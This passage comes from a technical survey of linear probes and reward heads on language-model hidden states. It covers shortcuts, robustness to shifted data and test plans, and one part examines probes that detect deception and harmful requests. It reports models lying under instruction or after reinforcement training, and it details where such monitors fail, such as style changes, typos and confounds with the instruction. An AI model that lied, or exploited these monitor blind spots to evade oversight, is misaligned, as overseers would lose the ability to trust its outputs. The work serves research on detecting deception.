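Benchmark scores can be ambiguous too. Li and colleagues ranked the edited captions with CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one head on the quarter of pairs where the edit lowered CLIP's score least, and another on the quarter where it lowered the score most. On the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench used to compare heads, the first head scored 59.7% and the second 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the second head did better on hallucination questions (78.4% to 72.0%), while the first did better on reasoning questions (63.4% to 56.8%).

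The hallucination gap is almost three times its standard error, and it reappeared in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 72.1% and 76.5%. How the two sets of pairs differ is less clear. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a text, while these captions average 150 words. In 43% of pairs, the edit falls past that limit, and the quarter with the smallest drop comes from those pairs. The two heads may therefore differ because one learned from early edits and the other from late ones, rather than because they learned about different kinds of fact. In either case, the same procedure produced two heads that scored nearly the same on one benchmark but had learned measurably different things.

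### What a one-word edit removes

The usual way to get a rejected response without human labels is to have a model write one. Such a response differs from a person's in accuracy, but also in author, length and style, and a head can learn to score any of those three instead. Li and colleagues trained a head to score people's captions above a model's captions of the same images. It got 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. The benchmark's responses all come from models, and the ones that looked more like human captions tended to be the worse answers.

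Changing one word in a caption keeps the author, style and word count the same in both versions, but three possible shortcuts remain.

The synthetic pairs differ in length, among other properties. Spliced captions are 18% shorter than the originals, and shuffled ones are 31% shorter. Training also compares each chosen caption with the damaged captions of seven other images, which can be of any length. After this training, scores fell with length in the 2-billion-parameter model (a correlation of −0.57) and rose with it in the 8-billion-parameter model (+0.44). In a benchmark category about bias, where length matters a great deal, the main heads for these models scored 99.8% and 18.7%, respectively. The same procedure produced the pairs for both models, so when the pairs only loosely constrain a property, the frozen model's geometry seems to determine how that property affects the head's scores.

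The heads could also have learned to detect editing, since the rejected caption in these pairs is always the edited one. Li and colleagues tested this with edits that keep a caption true. A head that detects editing should score the original higher after any edit. When the edit introduced an error, the original scored higher at least 93% of the time. When the edit was harmless, the original scored higher 51% of the time with the 2-billion-parameter model's head, which is about the even split expected from a head that responds only to accuracy. With the 8-billion-parameter model's head, the figure was 29%, so something about the harmless edits raised its scores. Length may be the reason, since that head tends to favour longer text.

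During reward model training, *DynaCF* (2026) makes harmless edits that change only the surface of a response, such as its formatting or stock phrases. It treats a large change in the margin, or a reversed ranking, as a sign that the model is relying on a shortcut, and reweights those pairs. This works only for surface features that someone has thought to edit.

The third candidate is the kind of fact that the edits change. A program that changes colours, numbers and positions teaches a head about those facts. Even if a one-word edit holds everything else constant, it may cover only a small part of what people mean by accuracy.

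### Reasoning modes that were also datasets

Some researchers try to remove a shortcut after the fact by subtracting it from the hidden states. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 tasks from each of three datasets. One dataset represented deductive reasoning, one inductive and one abductive (finding the best explanation for some observations). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

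The researchers then used regression to predict each hidden state from three features: the dataset it came from, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and retrained the probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the whole separation came from the format of the tasks.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because each dataset supplied exactly one type of reasoning. Predicting a vector from its dataset gives that dataset's average vector. Subtracting that average from each vector gives every dataset, and so every type of reasoning, an average of zero. *LEACE* (2023) proves that when every class has the same average, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. With a convex loss, replacing each example with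 its class average never raises a linear predictor's expected loss. If the averages are all equal, the predictor then gives every example the same output, so it does no better than a constant.

A model that represented deduction, induction and abduction perfectly, and contained no trace of format, would have produced the same fall to chance. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the subtracted averages slightly and so leaves very little of them behind. The theorem concerns loss and doesn't cover ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can keep an informative AUROC after the averages have been made equal. If one class has nine scores of 1 and one of −9, and the other has nine of −1 and one of 9, both average zero but the AUROC is 0.81. A logistic probe trained to minimise its loss can still learn almost nothing after the subtraction.

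The other checks don't settle the question. The probe was still nearly perfect on the two datasets with four answer options, so the number of options can't be the only cue. The remaining difference could be vocabulary, subject or type of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the dataset label may remove genuine signal, and they suggest subtracting only the number of options and the response length. When they compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, it matched the intended type in only 42.5% of cases. This is some evidence that the model reasons in much the same way throughout, but the comparison doesn't depend on the probe.

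The experiment shows that 100% accuracy was not evidence for separate reasoning modes. To show that the probe reads format, it would need deductive and inductive tasks in the same format, or one type of reasoning in several formats. Subtracting a shortcut is more informative when the shortcut and the label sometimes disagree. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes on adversarial LLMBar stayed well above chance after nine surface features were subtracted, and a linear effect of those features could not explain the remaining performance.

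### Honest and deceptive instructions

Probes for deception often learn from pairs in which only the instruction changes. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built an influential set of these pairs for *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes it. One system prompt tells the model to "pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply under both prompts and discard its last five tokens, which leaves text such as "The blue whale is the". They then train a logistic regression to predict from each remaining token's hidden state which prompt came before it.

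Because the reply is the same on both sides, its wording, length and truth can't be shortcuts, and neither reply is more of a lie than the other. This applies the matched-edit idea to the prompt instead of the response. The sides differ in the instruction and its effects on the model. A head trained on this contrast could be detecting an intention to deceive, role-playing, or just the word "deceptive" earlier in the text, and the contrast can't separate these because they vary together.

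These probes transfer to other data, reaching AUROCs of 0.96–0.999 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading, so they can't depend only on the exact wording of the training prompt. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted that the probes respond partly to whether a scenario involves deception, not only to whether the reply is deceptive. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, found that the probes often raised false alarms on text with no deceptive intent, including sarcasm, characters with mistaken beliefs, and an actor rehearsing a deceptive line.

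The wording of the instructions matters much more than the layer or the set of facts. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, the default pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, while a pair about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697.

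The researchers propose matching the prompt pair to the kind of deception. Over ten datasets, the default pair averaged 0.689, and a single replacement pair chosen on separate examples averaged 0.721. The best pair for each dataset averaged 0.797, but the researchers picked those pairs by their test scores, which inflates the figure. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Almost any of these contrasts is therefore easy to learn from its own examples, and the hard part is choosing one that teaches the right property.

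When the model writes its own replies, two behavioural rates show how far "the model was told to deceive" and "the model lied" overlap. The two agree under the honest instruction when the model doesn't lie, and under the deceptive one when it does. With equal numbers of each, Jayabahu gives the rate of agreement as

γ = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the share of replies that are lies under that instruction. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so γ was 0.785 and about a fifth of the replies could tell the two properties apart. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B obeyed every time, which gave γ = 1. Perfect obedience, which looks like clean data, makes the two properties impossible to separate.

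Luikham's comparison of instructed and spontaneous deception suggests that the instruction to deceive adds its own signal to the model's activations. Probes trained on instructed deception transferred best when they were trained on activations at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began. In spontaneous deception, probes detected little signal at that token, presumably because the prompt did not tell the model to deceive.

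### A secret told to an ally and a rival

Jayabahu built a game to study complete overlap. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The prompt also assigns a letter to each value at random, so the probe can't succeed by predicting which letter comes next.

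With an ally, the true bit is always the answer the task calls for, so training a probe only on allies to detect the truth gives the same probe as training it to detect the required answer. With a rival, the two labels are opposites. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so the probe's AUROCs for the two properties on rivals must add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to every rival. At the last layer, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on rivals, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. The same hidden states still encoded the truth, since a probe trained on allies and rivals together recovered the true bit from them with an AUROC of 1.000.

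Overlap in the training data doesn't determine which property the probe tracks. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. In those models, the probes trained on allies predicted the truth on rivals with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B shows that a probe can have perfect held-out accuracy on one kind of case and still fail on another. Jayabahu varied the wording of the system prompt and compared a probe retrained for each version with a probe trained only on a reference version. For one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally case correctly, but on the same set of rival cases, the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986.

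The fix is to train on both kinds of user, so that truth and required answer disagree in half the data. kalomaze's flipped labels do the same for confidence, which is right for real researchers and wrong for invented ones. This is hard to do in practice because it requires deceptive examples with known true answers, and someone monitoring a model that hasn't yet been caught lying may have none. The perfect score is also weaker evidence for the fix than it seems, because the mixed training set was about twice as large, and the bit was written in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a stored copy. When Gemma-2-9B had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of user still reached 1.000 in the deeper layers, but the model did not lie reliably in that version.

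### Truth against likelihood, persona and compliance

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for overlaps in existing probes. They had three models answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A lie here means a statement that contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, even if the character believes it. Most probes separated the two sets of answers well, but every false answer came with a character's prompt and every true one with the assistant's. To break that link, the researchers also placed both answers after the character's prompt.

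They then built three tests in which a true answer always goes with the absence of something that usually accompanies truth:

- **Likelihood:** a quiz awards points for wrong answers. After many rounds, the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but leaves the model free to agree or disagree.
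- **Compliance:** the prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13) and a wrong one as [11], with the brackets reversed in other examples.

The table gives AUROCs for truth on Llama 3.3 70B. Below 0.5, a probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
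|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions, same statement | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

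Pairing an answer with a prompt that didn't produce it doesn't by itself explain the steep falls in the second column. When the researchers instead placed both answers after the assistant's prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991.

The earlier probes did worst on the compliance test. Eight of the nine that von Klinski and colleagues tested scored below chance, and the ninth scored above it only because it was inverted on several other tests as well. Likelihood can't explain the results for the "Did you lie?" probe or the one trained on statements in a chat, which both scored 1.000 on the likelihood test, even though an answer that breaks the required format is probably also less likely.

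The last row of the table shows the researchers' fix. They added questions whose system prompt orders the model to answer "No" when the right answer is "Yes", or the reverse. Both answers go into the training set, and the correct one is labeled honest even though it disobeys the prompt. The obedient false answer had more than 99% of the probability, so truth conflicts with both compliance and likelihood in these examples. The questions also introduced a subject, chemical symbols, but leaving it out made almost no difference, so the gain seems to come from the conflict.

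The perfect scores on the three tests are weak evidence that the probe detects truth in general, because the researchers designed the training data to remove these overlaps. The scores on the characters' answers are stronger evidence, since the training data contained no such characters, but they are less uniform. On Gemma 3 27B, the repaired probe averaged 0.900 with both answers under the character's prompt, slightly below the 0.934 of the probe trained on truthful and false replies. The repaired probe's score fell to 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

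Even a probe that passes all three tests may track the wrong property. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on each test, but 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Some other property must have coincided with lying in its training data, and von Klinski and colleagues have not identified it.

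## What happens when the data change

A head that reads a shortcut keeps working wherever the shortcut holds. Even a head that reads the intended property can fail on data where the model represents that property differently. Calling a head robust therefore means little without naming a change. Robustness describes how one trained head handles one change in the data, such as new wording, a new style, a new topic, a new source or a surface cue that now points the wrong way. To measure it, a tester keeps the head's weights, layer and token fixed, changes one thing about the data and compares the results. For example, Razin and colleagues' linear heads ranked simple paraphrases perfectly, but that result does not show how they would handle a new topic.

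### Shifted thresholds and lost rankings

Many studies of changed data report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall sharply even when the head still ranks every response correctly. Suppose a head labels a response honest if its score is above 0. On familiar data, two honest responses score 2 and 3, and two dishonest ones score −2 and −1. On new data, every score is 4 points lower, so the honest responses score −2 and −1 and the dishonest ones −6 and −5. The head now labels everything dishonest, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, or to 0% if the test set contains only honest responses. But both honest responses still score higher than both dishonest ones, so the AUROC is still 1, and moving the threshold to −3 restores the accuracy without retraining.

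A shift like this occurs when the new data add roughly the same vector u to every hidden state, because every score then changes by w·u. If u differs between prompts but is the same for both responses to a prompt, it still cancels out of the margin. The three common measures therefore react to different problems:

| What happens to the scores | Accuracy at a fixed threshold | AUROC | Pairwise accuracy |
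|---|---|---|---|
| All shift by the same amount | Can collapse | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Each prompt's scores shift by a different amount | Can collapse | Can fall | Unchanged |
| The order within each prompt is lost | Falls | Usually falls | Falls towards 50% |

A head that only picks the better of two responses to one prompt has no threshold, so the first two problems don't affect it. They matter a great deal for a monitor that flags single responses.

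### Harmful requests from other datasets

Accuracy falls most for probes that detect harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's final hidden state, using harmless requests from Alpaca and harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the same datasets. They then tested the same classifiers, without retraining, on new harmless requests from Dolly and new harmful ones from HarmBench and AdvBench.

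Wang and colleagues summarise the losses in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, but the size depends heavily on whether the requests are harmful. Across seven models, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on the harmful sets and by only 4 to 21 points on the harmless set, Dolly. The classifiers mostly labelled unfamiliar requests harmless.

The errors on new data could come from a shifted threshold, a lost ranking or both. Each test set contains only one class, and the paper gives no AUROC, but the error rates put bounds on it. The classifier for Qwen2.5-7B trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 4.8% of Dolly and 0.5% of HarmBench. In the best case, harmful requests outrank harmless ones within both the flagged and unflagged groups. The ranking is then wrong only when a flagged harmless request is compared with an unflagged harmful one. This happens in 0.048 × 0.995, or about 4.8%, of comparisons,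 so the AUROC is 0.95. In the worst case, the ranking is right only when a flagged harmful request is compared with an unflagged harmless one, and the AUROC is 0.005. The ranking is therefore worse than the near-perfect one on familiar data, but it could be anything from good to almost completely reversed.

A second experiment is more informative because it changes the content and the phrasing separately. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers labelled only 8–37% of these requests harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the innocent requests without changing their meaning, accuracy rose to 83–100%. The classifiers were evidently responding to how people phrase harmful requests. They may also have been responding to the content, since the paper doesn't test whether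 a harmful request still scores higher than its innocent copy.

The researchers also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short phrases. On held-out requests from familiar datasets, these reached 84–100%, and most exceeded 95%. A probe's score of 98% on the same test is therefore weak evidence that it detects anything more than vocabulary. The classifiers' results don't prove that the probe uses the same words, and the researchers didn't compare the two methods on the new datasets, where a real difference might appear. The language models themselves labelled at least 96.5% of HarmBench and AdvBench correctly when asked directly, so the probes' failures don't mean the models couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

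### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Wang and colleagues trained each classifier on only two datasets, so the classifiers could easily learn to tell the datasets apart instead of the classes. Training on more datasets might reduce this problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained logistic regressions to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. With a random split, the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.996. When Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn and trained on the rest, the AUROC over all the held-out predictions was 0.912.

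The accuracy gap between the two kinds of test arose partly because 11 of the 17 datasets (after two were merged) contained only malicious or only benign prompts. For those 11, recognising the dataset was enough to know the label, and a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the hidden states 89% of the time. But single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap, which was still 12.5 points on the mixed datasets, excluding one that was almost entirely malicious.

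Fomin also checked which features lost their predictive value when a dataset was removed. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden states into features, then compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after each removal. A feature counted as a shortcut if its weight shrank sharply or changed sign. Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of the top features were shortcuts by this definition. Several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing directions that identify the dataset, failed to close the gap.

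David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the test with 29 datasets and five kinds of probe. The AUROC fell from 0.998 on a random split to 0.918 for the best probe on unseen datasets. That probe is not a linear head, because it learns how much attention to give each token. A linear probe on the last token of the user's message averaged 0.814 on the unseen datasets. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of changing the data. The 0.998 was calculated on all the datasets pooled together, so a probe could raise it by recognising examples from a dataset with only one class. The other two figures are averages over the seven datasets with both classes, where recognising the dataset doesn't help.

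At a fixed threshold, the linear probe correctly labelled 77.5% of prompts from unseen datasets. Its accuracy was 97.5% on one mixed dataset, but below 3% on a set of harmless conversations about using tools. A shifted threshold alone could explain the second result, because that set has only one class. On the mixed datasets, the linear probe's AUROC averaged 0.814 within datasets, and pooling the scores lowered it only to 0.796, so most of its loss there seems to come from the ranking within each dataset, not the level of the scores. For a small nonlinear network, pooling lowered the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.747, which suggests that its scores differed in level between datasets.

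Contrast pairs avoid the crudest form of this problem because both responses answer the same prompt, so recognising which dataset the prompt came from doesn't reveal which response was chosen. The problem returns if the chosen responses come from one source and the rejected ones from another, as when Li and colleagues paired captions written by people with captions written by a model.

### Ordinary typing errors

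Changes much smaller than a new dataset can also matter. David and colleagues used the same messages and linear probe but added about three typing errors to each message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or typing a period in place of a question mark. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.993. But with the threshold set so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless messages, the share of malicious messages it caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

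The researchers reset the threshold after adding the errors to keep false alarms at 1%, so a shifted threshold doesn't explain the drop in detection. The typical malicious message kept almost the same score, but one in twenty lost at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. A malicious message that falls below the highest-scoring 1% of harmless ones counts as a miss, even though it may still outscore nearly all the other harmless ones. AUROC compares malicious messages with all the harmless ones, so such a fall barely changes it. Anyone who needs a low rate of false alarms should also measure detection at that rate.

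Most of the accuracy loss from typing errors came from where the probe read the hidden state. A typing error rotated the hidden state at its own token by 43–56 degrees, but ten tokens later the effect was below 15% of its original size. A probe that reads the last token is therefore sensitive to errors near the end of the message. Retraining the probe on the average hidden state of the last 16 tokens cut the loss from 12 points to 0.9. Adding a fixed, neutral text of 30 tokens after the message and reading the hidden state at its end cut the loss to 0.6 points and raised accuracy on unseen datasets from 77.5% to 81.5%. Training the original probe on messages with errors cut the loss only to 3.7 points.

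These probes read prompts, while a reward head usually reads the end of a response. The head probably has the same weakness, so a pair in which only one response ends with a period is a poor test of anything other than the period.

### The same statements in another format

Some changes in the data do little harm to a probe's performance. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained truth probes on raw text, then tested them on held-out statements from the same collection, wrapped in the markers that separate turns in a chat. The probes still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 on Qwen3-8B, compared with about 0.98 for probes trained in the chat format. Adding markers to a familiar kind of statement changes the data much less than moving to answers that a model writes in conversation, so this result is compatible with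 von Klinski and colleagues' warning that a truth probe trained on plain statements can struggle in a chat.

Heads can have more trouble with rewording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded true and false statements in several ways that preserved their meaning, using four model families and four datasets. It estimated how far each reworded statement was from the model's training data using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The paper concludes that the separation between true and false statements relies on superficial resemblance to that data. This counts against treating a head as a detector of knowledge, since someone who knows a fact should recognise it in unusual wording.

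Similar accuracy on two wordings shows that a head is robust to rewording only if the same head was tested on both. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained probes on a model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question about its own honesty. Changing the question from whether it had lied to whether it had been honest or truthful lowered the median balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, from 0.82 to 0.79. But the researchers trained a new probe for each wording, so the result shows that the method works with several questions. A probe trained on one question might do much worse on another.

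### Misleading words and new topics

Text-only baselines are most useful when surface cues suggest the wrong answer. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four models for whether a user's request requires outside information, processing of that information, or an action that changes something, such as a booking. They trained one linear probe for each of these yes-or-no properties and counted a request as correct only if all three predictions were right, so guessing would get 12.5%.

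They also wrote 220 requests with misleading words. One is for the number of USB-C cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests a need for live data, but the request already states that the report lists 44. The table compares the probes on Llama 3.1 8B with classifiers that use only the text.

| Method | Main test | Misleading requests | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 94.0% | 60.5% | 33.6 |
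| Word and phrase counts | 83.3% | 38.6% | 44.6 |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% | 50.1 |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% | 46.9 |

The probes' accuracy fell by a third, to 60.5%, so they relied partly on cues that also mislead the text classifiers. But their lead over the best baseline grew from 8 points to almost 22, which is decent evidence that the hidden states contain information about the requirements beyond vocabulary. Without the baselines, the drop would look like proof that the probes had learned only surface cues.

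The misleading words probably don't account for the whole fall in accuracy. These are new requests, not reworded versions of the main test, and each was designed to mislead on only one property. The probes got that property right in 79.1% of cases but all three right in only 60.5%. In 18.6% of cases, then, they got the targeted property right and at least one other wrong, so the requests must have been difficult in other ways too.

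The main test in the same study also gives some evidence that probes can stay accurate when the topic or source changes. Of its 920 requests, 400 came from five domains that the researchers kept out of their scenario-based training data, and another 200 came from benchmarks not used for training. The Llama probes made 55 errors in total, so even if all of them fell among those 600 requests, accuracy on those requests would be about 91%.

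Accuracy fell more on a harder property. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen3-14B to predict whether a reviewer had found misconduct in a response. The topics included flattery, invented statistics and attempts to gain influence. Accuracy was 88.2% on the training topics and 81.0% on topics left out of training. The researchers used the 88.2% score to choose the layer and other settings, so it is probably a little too high, and the true drop from changing the topic may be slightly less than 7 points. The accuracy of a reviewer fine-tuned by adding small matrices to the same model fell only from 93.9% to 90.6%.

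An average over topics can hide a failure on one of them. Dietz and colleagues found that their fine-tuned reviewers transferred well to most topics but did very badly on invented statistics unless the training data included them. They suggest that a model may represent deliberately departing from the user's interests differently from fabricating something it doesn't recognise as false. This result is for the reviewers, not the linear probes, but the knowledge head might have the same problem, which would matter because its purpose is to penalise fabrication.

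### Training on several styles

When a head fails after a change in the data, an obvious remedy is to add examples of that change to its training data, which may also help with related changes. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes to distinguish answers that Gemma 3 models gave when told to be honest from answers they gave when told to lie. On the plain answers, the AUROC was at least 0.998 in all four model sizes. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate, poetic or sarcastic, and tested the same probes. In the largest model (27 billion parameters), the average AUROC fell to 0.485, slightly below chance.

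As a remedy, Kumar added answers in four styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The new probe's AUROC averaged 0.983 on the unseen styles, while a probe trained only on plain answers at the same layer reached 0.921. Nearly all of the improvement came from two styles, Shakespearean and sarcastic. The earlier AUROC of 0.485 came from a different layer, so it is not a fair baseline.

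If the layer explains the difference, as Kumar says, it may matter more than the extra styles. Probes at both layers scored at least 0.99 on plain answers, so an ordinary held-out test would not show which one still works when the style changes. A tester could instead choose the layer by its performance on a few changed datasets, then use others for the final score.

Even with varied styles, lying is still confounded with being told to lie. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the right answer despite being told to lie. The probes scored these as high as the real lies, which suggests that the probes detect the instruction. Training on more styles may only have made the probes detect the instruction in more settings.

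Probes did worse on a different kind of deception than on a different style. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK, where the model's answers contradict its apparent beliefs. A probe trained on MASK itself scored 1.00. The first probe still picked up the difference between honest and deceptive answers, but it tended to score the honest ones as more deceptive. Nobody could know to reverse its scores without labelled examples from the new data.

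### Length, hedging and flattery

Simple properties can carry over from artificial data to quite different text. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for directions that bias five existing reward models. For length, they took correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a model expand them to an average of 477 words. The difference between the two average hidden states, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then removed the part of each hidden state h that lies along p:

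h′ = h − (p·h)p

For a linear reward head w, this changes the score to

w·h′ = w·h − (p·h)(w·p)

so it subtracts whatever the response gained by extending along the length direction.

Fein and colleagues applied the mathematics direction to RewardBench 2, which also covers chat and safety. In the reward model whose scores most favored long text, the rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy over the five models changed little, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In one newer model, however, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31. They count this as a success because that model had scored long correct answers to mathematics problems too low.

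They found something similar for expressions of uncertainty. They built a direction from pairs of answers that differ only in whether they begin with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Removing this direction changed which response a reward model preferred in some RewardBench 2 cases, and according to GPT-5.1, the newly preferred responses expressed more uncertainty. This suggests that a direction for hedging can transfer from very short artificial answers to ordinary ones. It also means that the knowledge head could easily pick up hedging, which often accompanies an admission of ignorance but isn't the same thing.

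Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, was harder to correct. Removing a direction for agreement made the reward models less likely to favour agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, but it also reduced helpful agreement or had other drawbacks. The experiment found that good and bad agreement share much of the same direction, so a linear correction can't remove one without the other, even on artificial data.

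### A test plan for the knowledge head

kalomaze's table covers one way of making pairs, with famous and invented researchers and disclaimers that began with a prefilled note. A useful plan starts with a baseline of about 300 new researchers, half real and half invented, with pairs made in the same way. The tester then fixes the head's weights, layer and token, and changes one thing at a time. Wherever possible, the questions should stay the same, so that a fall can't come from harder questions, as it may have done in Choo and colleagues' study.

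| Change | What stays the same | If the ranking holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword both answers and match their final punctuation | Question, claims and style | The head doesn't need the original wording | It relies on particular phrases or on how answers end |
| Make disclaimers formal and confident answers chatty | Question and claims | The prefilled note's style isn't essential | The head partly reads style |
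| Make disclaimers long for real people and short for invented ones, then reverse this | Question and basic claim | Length isn't decisive | The head adds a bonus or penalty for length |
| Replace only the name in a question, from real to invented | All other words in the question | The head responds to the name | It relies on other details in the question |
| Ask about real and invented medicines or places | How the pairs are made | The distinction extends beyond people | It is specific to researchers |
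| Use disclaimers that Qwen3-8B writes without the note | Question and confident answer | The head works on natural disclaimers | It partly detects instructed ones |
| Use obscure real researchers whom the model describes correctly | Type of question and answers | Fame isn't necessary | The head treats obscure people as invented |
| Compare true and false answers about famous researchers | Person, style and length | The head also tracks accuracy | It may recognise only the name |

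The last test goes beyond what the head learned from the training pairs. Accuracy near 50% on this test wouldn't contradict kalomaze's result, but it would rule out using the head as a general detector of false claims.

Disclaimers also contain many negative words, so the tester could add confident answers with just as many, such as "She did not study in Paris". In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) controlled for negation by replacing "not" with a meaningless marker. If the marker changes the head's score as much as "not" does, the extra word is responsible rather than the negation.

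Every test should include a text-only baseline. A linear classifier based on the word counts in each answer is especially informative here, because the flipped labels mean it can't succeed by favoring disclaimers in general. If it scores well above 50%, the wording of the answers must indicate whether the researcher is real, for instance through traces of Wikipedia. A fairer comparison would be a small text model that can combine the question with the answer. If its accuracy matches the head's on the original pairs but drops much more on the changed ones, the hidden states probably provide information beyond the text cues.

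The tester should record pairwise accuracy, accuracy at a fixed threshold, and AUROC. If pairwise accuracy holds but accuracy at a fixed threshold falls sharply, the head can still choose between two answers to one question, but it needs a new threshold before it can flag single answers. If AUROC also falls while pairwise accuracy holds, the scores differ in level between questions, and no single threshold will work well. A fall in pairwise accuracy means the head has become worse at ranking answers to the same question. With 300 researchers per test, a fall from 99% to 97% could easily be chance, but a fall to 89% could not.

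When a head fails on changed data, the next step is to train a new head on part of that data and test it on the rest. Jayabahu recommends reporting the new head's results beside the original's. If the new head succeeds, the hidden states still contain the distinction but the old weights miss it, so more varied training pairs may fix the problem. If the new head also fails, the distinction may not be linearly decodable at that layer and token, or there may be too few examples to find it. If the old head scores well below 50%, it ranks most pairs in the wrong order, usually because it relies on a property whose relationship to the correct ranking has reversed.

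Once the tester has used a change in the data to repair the head, that change is no longer a fair test of it. The tester should therefore keep half of the styles, topics and sources out of training until the end, as in Kumar's experiment. Even then, the results apply only to Qwen3-8B with its current weights, because training the model itself changes the hidden states that the head reads.

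## What a readable distinction shows about the model

A head that passed every test in this plan would rank answers reliably. But because the head is a separate function attached to Qwen3-8B, its success wouldn't show that Qwen3-8B had learned the distinction in training, or that the distinction affects what the model writes.

Researchers who use probes have argued for years about what a probe's accuracy shows about a network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict properties such as grammatical form. Early researchers often took a high score to mean that the network had learned the property, and sometimes that the network relied on it. Critics then asked what to compare the score with, whether the probe had learned the property itself instead of reading it from the network, and whether the network used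 the information the probe had found. Their controls also apply to reward heads.

### Four claims and the gaps between them

When a probe succeeds, people may have any of four claims in mind:

1. The information is in the input text.
2. A linear function can recover it from a hidden state.
3. Training made it recoverable, so the same network with random weights would do worse.
4. The model uses it to produce its output.

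Each of these can be true while the next one is false.

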